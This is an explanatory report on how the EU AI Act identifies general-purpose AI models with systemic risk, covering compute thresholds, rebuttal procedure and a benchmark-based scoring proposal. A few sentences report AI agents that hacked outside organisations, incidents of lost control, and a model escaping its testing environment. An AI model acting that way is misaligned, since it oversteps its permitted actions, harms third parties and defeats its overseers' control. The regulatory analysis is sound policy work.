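# How the EU AI Act could identify general-purpose AI models with systemic risk: capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks and number of users

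## How the AI Act decides which models pose systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The first proposal, from 2021, covered only AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that scores loan requests, and graded them by the risk of their use. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes how the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 led legislators to cover the models underneath the applications as well. A language model has no single use to grade, so legislators needed another measure. According to *AI Act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

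Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of a smaller group of models, the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short), have heavier duties to test for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The Act sets out which models belong to that group in a few definitions, two articles and an annex.

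### The vocabulary

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are released on the market.

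Generality is hard to check directly, so in July 2025 the European Commission supplied a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model above this threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own interpretation.

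A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A chip that performed a quadrillion operations a second would need about three years to reach 10^23 and more than three centuries to reach 10^25, the figure that matters for systemic risk. Developers get there much sooner by running thousands of chips at once.

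A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple one might contain 500 mathematics problems with known answers, and the model's score would be the share it gets right. Capability benchmarks, like this one, measure how well a model performs. Safety benchmarks test for dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies, or measure how easily a user can get the model to help with something it should refuse.

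The Act defines *systemic risk* in Article 3(65) as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach (which Article 3 does not define) or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on one model. The European Commission's examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

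The heavier duties apply to a model because of its capability or impact, and a regulator does not first have to show that the model poses one of these dangers. The justification, given in recital 111 of the Act's preamble, is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Act therefore uses high capability as a proxy for risk, and whether a given model is in fact dangerous comes up mainly when its provider contests the classification.

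### Two routes into the class

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, contains two conditions, and meeting either is enough.

Under Article 51(1)(a), the capability route, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". This classification applies automatically, without a decision from the Commission. Under Article 51(2), any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities.

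Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model if it decides that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those under point (a). It can act on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. This route exists for models that the compute threshold misses. The words "or an impact" suggest that something besides technical ability can count, which matters a good deal for a model with middling benchmark scores and very many users.

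In a 2025 question-and-answer page, the European Commission said it expected the set of models with systemic risk to change as the technology advances and society adapts. It described the set as the most advanced models "at that point in time", together with any that have an equivalent impact. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and also covers supplementing the "benchmarks and indicators". A delegated act is secondary legislation by which the Commission amends or supplements details of a law without reopening the law itself.

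A benchmark score could therefore affect a model's classification in three ways. The Commission could set a threshold score in a delegated act, and the provider of a model that reached it would presumably have to notify the Commission, as providers of models above 10^25 FLOP do now. A provider could cite low scores to argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission could also consider an individual model's scores when deciding whether to designate it. User numbers matter mainly in designation, although recital 111 also allows thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect.

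### The Annex XIII criteria

The annex has seven points, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13* along with recital 111. The first three points describe what went into the model, which is only indirect evidence of what it can do.

| Point | Criterion | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets | Capability, indirectly |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Capability, indirectly |
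| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or a combination of other variables such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training | Capability, indirectly |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Capability |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the number of tasks without additional training, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability |
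| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach, with a presumption at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Users |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Users |

The only number in the list is the 10,000 business users in point (f). The Commission must take all seven points into account, but the annex has no weights, no minimum scores and no rule for combining them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", which leaves the Commission wide discretion. It has given one hint of how it might use that discretion, in guidance on AI agents, where it noted that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. So a single feature under point (e) could apparently decide whether a model is designated.

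The annex has no separate point for safety benchmarks. Point (e) covers evaluations of capabilities, so a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen fits easily. A test of whether a model tends to deceive its users fits less well, because it measures the model's inclinations, which the annex does not mention. The Commission could amend the list, since Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

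### From notification to the public list

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the procedure, which begins with the provider. A company whose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has planned a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows well before the run ends that it will cross the presumption threshold, and its two weeks start when it knows. The notification must include the information that shows the condition is met.

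The *General FAQ* differs slightly from the law here, because it ties notification to the compute threshold, while Article 52(1) ties it to high-impact capabilities, which are only presumed from compute. Under the Act's wording, a provider would also have to notify the Commission of a model that matched the best in the world but was trained with less compute than the threshold. Without an agreed way to measure capabilities, it is unclear when that provider's two weeks to notify would begin.

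Along with the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the European Commission's approach, the provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it, or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The burden of proof is on the provider, and Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for its answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end once it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

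The Commission may also start the process itself, by designating a model on the basis of Annex XIII or by designating a systemic-risk model that its provider failed to notify. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, and the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. A provider could presumably argue that newer models have overtaken its own, which fits the idea of a class defined by the most advanced models of the day. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

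Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first list.

### What classification costs a provider

Article 55 places additional duties on the provider of a systemic-risk model. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. The exemptions that spare open-source developers some of the basic paperwork do not apply to systemic-risk models.

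Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi notes that most leading Western developers have signed the code, with Meta the main exception. A provider that does not sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, which includes the largest developers. The Commission can also order corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Refusing an information request is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect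 AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Who decides

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, but the European Commission alone enforces those on general-purpose models. It does this through a department called the AI Office. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission, so the Office has no separate legal standing. The tasks the Commission gives the Office include developing "tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating the capabilities and reach of models, and classifying those with systemic risk.

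The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed at the start of June 2026, provides outside expertise. Its 60 members, most of them academics, serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. The panel's tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate models. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

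The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. Point (a) of *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the panel send one when it suspects that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", and point (b) when it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4), on designation, refers to alerts under point (a), which looks like a drafting slip because one would expect point (b) to lead to designation. The discrepancy should have little effect, because Article 51 mentions panel alerts without restriction and the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative.

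An alert allows the Commission to investigate a model, and to test it as part of the investigation, after informing the board of member-state representatives, but it does not bind the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and appoint panel members directly as evaluators. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can therefore run benchmarks itself in an evaluation, without relying on the scores that developers publish.

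### The Joint Research Centre studies

The Commission has no settled method for using such tests, or a count of users, to classify models. The most detailed attempts to develop one come from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC coordinated an international pool of outside experts, in close contact with the AI Office. In October 2025, it announced the six external studies that resulted.

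Three of the papers cover the disputed criteria. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* deals with capability benchmarks, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* with safety benchmarks, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* with the number of users. The others deal with training compute, which models count as general-purpose, and when a modified model becomes a new one.

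The studies set out their authors' proposals, which the Commission has not adopted as policy and providers have no duty to follow. But the work informed the guidelines of July 2025, and the JRC expects the findings to feed into later regulation. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the authors, now sits on the scientific panel.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. One likely reason is limited resources, as the AI Office competes with the industry it supervises for scarce specialists.

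In an early test of the Act, the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. The question arises because Article 3(63) excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. Benchmarks and user counts would not settle whether the chapter applies to such a model.

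In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that, according to an internal document, the Commission had "de-prioritized" several planned rules, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The Commission's top priority was the procedural rules for enforcement, which it adopted in July. Its priorities also included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which added that it was unclear whether the de-prioritised items had been ruled out for the whole year.

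The threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25 FLOP, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review". No public sign has appeared since then of a delegated act changing the threshold or adding a benchmark. As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, the Commission has also not designated any model under Article 51(1)(b) or published the list that Article 52(6) requires. It did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but under a different law and as a very large online search engine, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That decision covers the service and does not settle the status of the underlying models under the AI Act.

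Providers may well have notified the Commission of models in private, but outsiders have to work out for themselves which models count as posing systemic risk. The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, did this in August 2026 when it checked which developers had published their training summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the lab treated two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, as systemic-risk models because of their size, their technical advances and their place at the frontier.

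## What "high-impact capabilities" means and why training compute stands in for it

The capability route is based on Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and doesn't specify any ability or level of skill. A harmless model would therefore qualify if no model on the market were better, and being able to help an amateur build a weapon would not be enough for a model to qualify.

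A regulator therefore has to decide which models to compare with, and the Act does not specify how many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calls a model "frontier" only if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of the six JRC studies, suggests concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Two or three companies could fill a list of five, whereas a list of 20 would include models from several second-tier developers.

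The definition also leaves open which abilities to compare, and the choice can change which models qualify. For example, model X might score 90 in mathematics and 60 in biology, model Y 60 and 90, and model Z 80 in both. If a model has to match the best score in every subject, none of the three qualifies. If one subject is enough, X and Y qualify. If the average counts, only Z does, with 80 against 75 for the other two. *Recital 111* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, calls for thresholds that predict a model's generality as well as its capabilities. That suggests some kind of average, but the recital does not explain how to calculate one.

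The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) compare a new model with the most advanced models "at the time of notification", which can be before training has started. Training runs typically take two to six months, so the Commission may have to compare a forecast of the new model with models that will be out of date when it is released. This works against the provider, since a model that looks ordinary at its release may have looked advanced half a year earlier.

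### What happens when the frontier moves

According to the guidelines, the Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to move as capabilities increase, and does not take the definition to mean "a fixed level of capabilities".

Suppose a model released in 2026 is among the best in the world and can guide a biology student through several difficult steps in growing a dangerous virus. By 2028 its developer hasn't changed it, but a dozen other models are far better at everything. Under Article 3(64), the 2026 model no longer has high-impact capabilities because it doesn't match the most advanced models, even though it can still give the student exactly the same help.

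In practice, the model would stay in the class until the Commission raised the threshold. Its training compute stays the same, so the presumption still applies to it, and Article 52 gives a right to reassessment only to providers of designated models. If one company suddenly leapt ahead, every other model would also, on a strict reading, immediately fall short of the frontier without having become any safer.

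The usual reply is that society changes too, which the European Commission's question-and-answer page gives as one reason the set of systemic-risk models may change. Erben and colleagues write that other AI models may help defend against an older model's risks, or that society may have become more resilient to the harm.

Software security is probably the best case for this reply. A model that finds flaws in programs is most dangerous when it first appears. Once programmers have used it to find and fix the flaws in their own code, an attacker with the same model has fewer to exploit. The reply is much weaker for biology, because vaccines and the screening of DNA orders take years to put in place, and a better language model does not supply them. The definition treats the two cases alike, because a model falls behind when newer models improve on it, whether or not anyone has adapted to what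 it can do.

An old model can still add danger after better ones become available, because people looking for help may not be able to get it from the better ones. A 2028 model that runs on its developer's servers may refuse a request that the 2026 model will answer once someone has downloaded it and removed its safeguards. The Commission acknowledges on its question-and-answer page that safeguards are easier to remove from openly released models.

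An absolute standard would avoid these problems. The Commission could list the abilities it considers dangerous, with a test for each, and keep every model that passes a test in the class, however old it is. Providers would know the target in advance, and one company's breakthrough would not affect whether other companies' models belong in the class. But someone would have to decide how much ability is dangerous, and Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". The class would also keep growing as cheaper methods let small companies match what only the largest could do a few years before, and the AI Office does not have the staff to handle an unlimited number of models.

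Which standard is better depends on the purpose of the classification, a question that Erben and colleagues leave to policymakers. A relative standard is suited to learning early about new capabilities, and it directs scarce attention to the models that nobody understands yet. Covering every model with a certain ability requires a fixed threshold. The dangers that the Commission lists, such as biological incidents, require at least some coverage of this kind, so a relative test with an absolute minimum would suit them better than the present wording. Designation could perhaps provide that minimum, but Article 51(1)(b) also refers to capabilities "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, so an overtaken model could stay in the class only because of its "impact".

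### Why the Act uses training compute

None of this can be measured before a model exists, and legislators wanted an early signal, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act came into force, and describes the threshold as an initial one.

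A developer can work out the figure in advance from the design of the model. For most language models, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the calculation that then adjusts the parameters takes about four more. This gives the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

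The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed the chips actually achieve, usually between 20 and 60 percent. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Where developers have published enough to try both methods, the results differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the models' training compute ranges over several powers of ten.

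Erben and colleagues give several reasons for relying on training compute. Developers know it before training begins, when no benchmark results are available. Outsiders can partly check it without seeing trade secrets, for example by asking the cloud company that rented out the chips. It rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. It also correlates with ability. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token, which is what the main phase of training teaches them to do.

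Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks fairly well, but according to Erben and colleagues, it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This matters because the worst dangers depend on particular abilities. Knowing that a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train gives a rough idea of how good it is overall, but very little idea of whether it can help with a virus.

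The study also considers a threshold in money, which would be easier to explain to the public. But computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and developers disagree on whether to count salaries and failed experiments. Estimates of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run also differ. Erben and colleagues put it at about $7 million, while the Commission's 2024 estimate was tens of millions of euros.

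### Where compute misleads

The most familiar weakness of training compute as a proxy is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, through better data, designs and training methods. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a test of school mathematics after additional training that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. A model trained today with 10^25 FLOP, or with slightly less than that threshold, can do far more than one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

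LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) added distillation and reinforcement learning to the list of things that undermine the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model gains some of the large model's ability. Whether any of the large model's computation counts towards the small model's total depends on the accounting method. Recital 111 includes the computation used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly updates the model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their rule would exclude the computation used to train the large model, as well as the computation used to generate its text if that text could serve to train any number of other models.

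Such rules can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the positions it produced were useful only to the program at that stage of its training. Leaving it out would make the total about 500 times smaller.

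The threshold does not count computation at the time of use. A model that reasons at length before answering, or that writes 100 answers and picks the best, can outperform a larger model that answers at once. Erben and colleagues exclude this computation from a threshold aimed at developers because the customer often decides how long a model runs. That makes sense as an accounting rule, but it means that the same training compute can correspond to quite different abilities, depending on how much the user is willing to pay.

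A threshold may also influence what developers build. Merging two separately trained models adds up their compute but not their abilities, so a company near the limit has a reason to avoid merging even where it is useful. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on principle to one-dimensional thresholds, which it regards as a departure from the Act's technologically neutral approach to AI systems.

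Erben and colleagues accept most of the criticism but answer that the threshold does not need to be perfect. It is meant to catch the largest models, and the Commission can designate smaller ones that turn out to be dangerous. This answer is good in principle, but it depends on a procedure that the Commission has not visibly used, with criteria that it has put off developing. The guidelines weaken the answer further by treating the compute thresholds (one for new models and one for modified ones) as the only triggers for notification until a delegated act adds others. On that reading, a provider whose model matched the best in the world with compute below the threshold would have no duty to notify anyone, even though Article 52(1) appears to require it.

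### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. Epoch found 33 such models, and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. It labels nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative.

Where a company has published nothing useful, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which would have put the model above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The Commission has better information, since providers must state the compute to two significant figures in their notification and explain how they arrived at it.

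Second-hand counts for 2026 conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology blog, attributed a count of 12 models to Epoch's data of 20 April and more than 30 to an update in May. Epoch had listed 33 a year earlier, so 12 cannot be a full count, and the jump probably came from a change in which models were included. The total in December 2026 is almost certainly well above 33, because old models stay on the list and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

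Forecasts mostly agree that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow, but they disagree widely on how much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues looked only as far as August 2026, but their range was wider, from 25 to 2,007.

The list also shows that the presumption no longer matches the definition well. It includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, and xAI's Grok-3, which was trained with about 46 times as much compute as Inflection-2. Not all of these were among the most advanced models of 2025, let alone 2026.

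### The dispute over raising it

According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52(2) already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a stronger one.

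Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the present one catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list in mid-2025, 25 have a numerical estimate of training compute, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Both models from the French company Mistral, the only EU developer on the list, would have fallen below the new threshold.

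Whether the threshold should rise depends on whether the standard is absolute or relative. Under an absolute standard, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering a given ability, because that ability takes less compute as methods become more efficient. Under a relative standard, which covers only the leading models, the threshold would have to rise, because the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. Limited staff and societal adaptation are also reasons to raise it. The Act's definition is relative, so under it the case for a higher threshold is strong. But some models would then leave the class even though their abilities had not changed, as in the example of the virus.

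A higher threshold would also soon be outdated if training compute kept growing at its recent rate of about tenfold every year and a half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. If the central projection is roughly right, the threshold the JRC study recommended in October 2025 already covers more than the 10 to 20 models it was meant for.

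Erben and colleagues therefore consider regular revision more important than any single number, and suggest a review twice a year. They also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025, when that run was Grok-3's, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of Epoch's 25 models would have remained above it. But a company could not plan for a threshold that depends on its competitors' next models, and the leading developers could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

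Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider effort to simplify EU digital rules and planned to brief member states that September. Bertuzzi wrote that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the figure, although governments and experts had urged it to. The figure is now three years old, and no decision on it has become public since.

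### How a provider can rebut the presumption

Until the training compute threshold changes, a company with an unremarkable model above it has to argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The guidelines explain what the Commission expects from that argument.

The most direct argument against the presumption is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider should submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results or, if training is not finished, results forecast from smaller versions of the model. The Commission strongly advises including any other relevant information, such as the number of parameters, the training data and methods, the tools the model is likely to use and the length of text it can handle. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

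Compute still counts in this assessment. The further a model is above the threshold, the harder it will be to persuade the Commission, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a much better chance than one at 2 × 10^26. That is reasonable, because average performance tends to rise with compute. The guidelines do not list the models that count as most advanced, or give a score below which a provider can be sure of succeeding. A company that notifies before training has the hardest task, because it has to compare a model that does not exist yet with an unspecified standard.

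A provider may also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not count existing or planned safeguards in support of this argument, so a provider cannot avoid classification by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests or that a filter blocks them. In the Commission's view, the risk remains and needs continuous attention, and the safeguards are part of the provider's duties under Article 55.

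Exempting a provider for its safeguards would be self-defeating, because the provider would then have no duty under Article 55 to test or maintain them. Still, the exclusion may seem harsh on careful developers, and it leaves unclear what argument could succeed on this ground. The guidelines give no example. Perhaps a model could qualify for exemption if its outstanding abilities all lay in a harmless field, though such a general-purpose model is hard to imagine.

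Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable. The Commission can reverse its decision after such a change, or if the original information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

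## Turning benchmark scores into a capability threshold

A provider can cite benchmark results to rebut the presumption, but the Commission has not specified which benchmarks count or how low a score would have to be. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a way to settle both points. Under their method, a model has high-impact capabilities if its combined score on several benchmarks is at least as high as a reference model's. They offer this only as a way to measure capabilities and treat its suitability for classification under Article 51 as outside the scope of their study.

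### One number from many tests

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the method relies on this pattern. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto examined it in a 2024 paper on "observational scaling laws". A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. Researchers normally look for one by training a series of models of different sizes, but Ruan and colleagues used the benchmark results of existing models. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues' summary of the paper, three underlying measures accounted for 97 percent of the variation in those results and correlated with benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Capability on these measures also rose by a roughly constant amount each time training compute doubled.

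A regulator could therefore measure directly what the compute threshold only estimates, and would also pick up gains from better data and training methods.

The statistical technique is principal component analysis. Suppose a chart shows each model as a dot, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. Models that do well in one tend to do well in the other, so the dots form a long cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and it preserves more of the difference between the models than any other straight line. A model's position along this line is its overall score. With four benchmarks the cloud has four dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

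Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this component as "general capabilities". A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at everything else would not score highly on the component, which fits recital 111's emphasis on generality.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The study proposes rules for choosing the benchmarks in the basket. A benchmark should be generally accepted, which could mean that more than 100 papers cite it or that companies use it to compare leading models. It should test general ability, or at least a skill that the rest of the basket leaves out, and not specific failures or propensities. It must not be saturated, which Hobbhahn and colleagues define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the ceiling. Its questions should be public if providers are to test their own models, though the regulator could keep some hidden to detect cheating. It should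 also be cheap and quick to run. A benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run, or takes one skilled person more than three days, is probably too expensive or too slow, and the regulator would then pick a subset of its tasks.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks that could meet these rules, but use only four in their worked example.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | In the example |
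|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions in many subjects, with ten options each | Yes |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Yes |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve mathematics problems from the hardest of five levels | Yes |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 tasks) | Fix faults in real software, using tools | No |
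| MLE-bench (the "lite" version) | Carry out machine-learning engineering, using tools | No |

The example therefore leaves out the two benchmarks that test whether a model can work as an agent. This is a significant gap because the Commission may give weight to autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate a model.

The rules also conflict, because models improve during the time a benchmark needs to collect 100 citations. HumanEval was the most cited of the six, with 5,561 citations in July 2025, but Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought it might no longer distinguish between the best models.

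### A three-step screen

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages, because most models are far below the frontier and do not need every test. The provider starts with MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway. A model that scores below 65 percent is classified as not having high-impact capabilities, and testing stops. Otherwise the provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40 and 45 percent. Only a model that reaches these minimums has to take the remaining tests, including the expensive agent benchmarks, and receive an overall score. The percentages are illustrative.

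Applied to the study's own table of 33 models, the screen would eliminate 19 at the first step and three at the second, leaving 11 for the full basket. The wording is unclear about whether a model drops out at the second step if it misses either minimum or only if it misses both. This affects whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passes the second step, because it misses only one, with 35.9 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45.2 percent on MATH-level-5. The outcome is the same under both readings because the model's overall score is too low.

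A screen of this kind can also exclude a model that the full score would have placed above the threshold. A model that scored 64 percent on MMLU-Pro and matched OpenAI's o1-mini on the other three tests would get an overall score of about 2.25, far above the study's example threshold of 0.99. Small models trained intensively in mathematics and programming might have roughly this profile. A regulator could reduce the risk by setting the first minimum well below the reference model's result, but this would require more testing.

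### The formula

To calculate the overall score, the regulator needs a table of results for many models, from weak to strong. For each benchmark it works out the mean *m* and the spread *s* of the scores, and then replaces each score *x* with (*x* − *m*) / *s*. This standardisation puts the benchmarks on a common scale, so that one with widely scattered results does not dominate. The principal component analysis then assigns each benchmark a coefficient *v*, and a model's score is the sum over all benchmarks:

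score = Σ *v* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Once the table is fixed, so are *v*, *m* and *s*, and a provider only has to multiply its own results by a set of weights. For the four benchmarks in the example, with results as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is

score = 2.60*a* + 3.27*b* + 2.30*c* + 1.98*d* − 5.25

where *a* is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, *b* on GPQA-diamond, *c* on MATH-level-5 and *d* on HumanEval. A score of zero is the average for the models in the table. GPQA-diamond seems to count for the most, but its weight is high mainly because models' results on it are closer together, so each percentage point means more. After standardisation the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, with shares of 26, 25, 25 and 23 percent.

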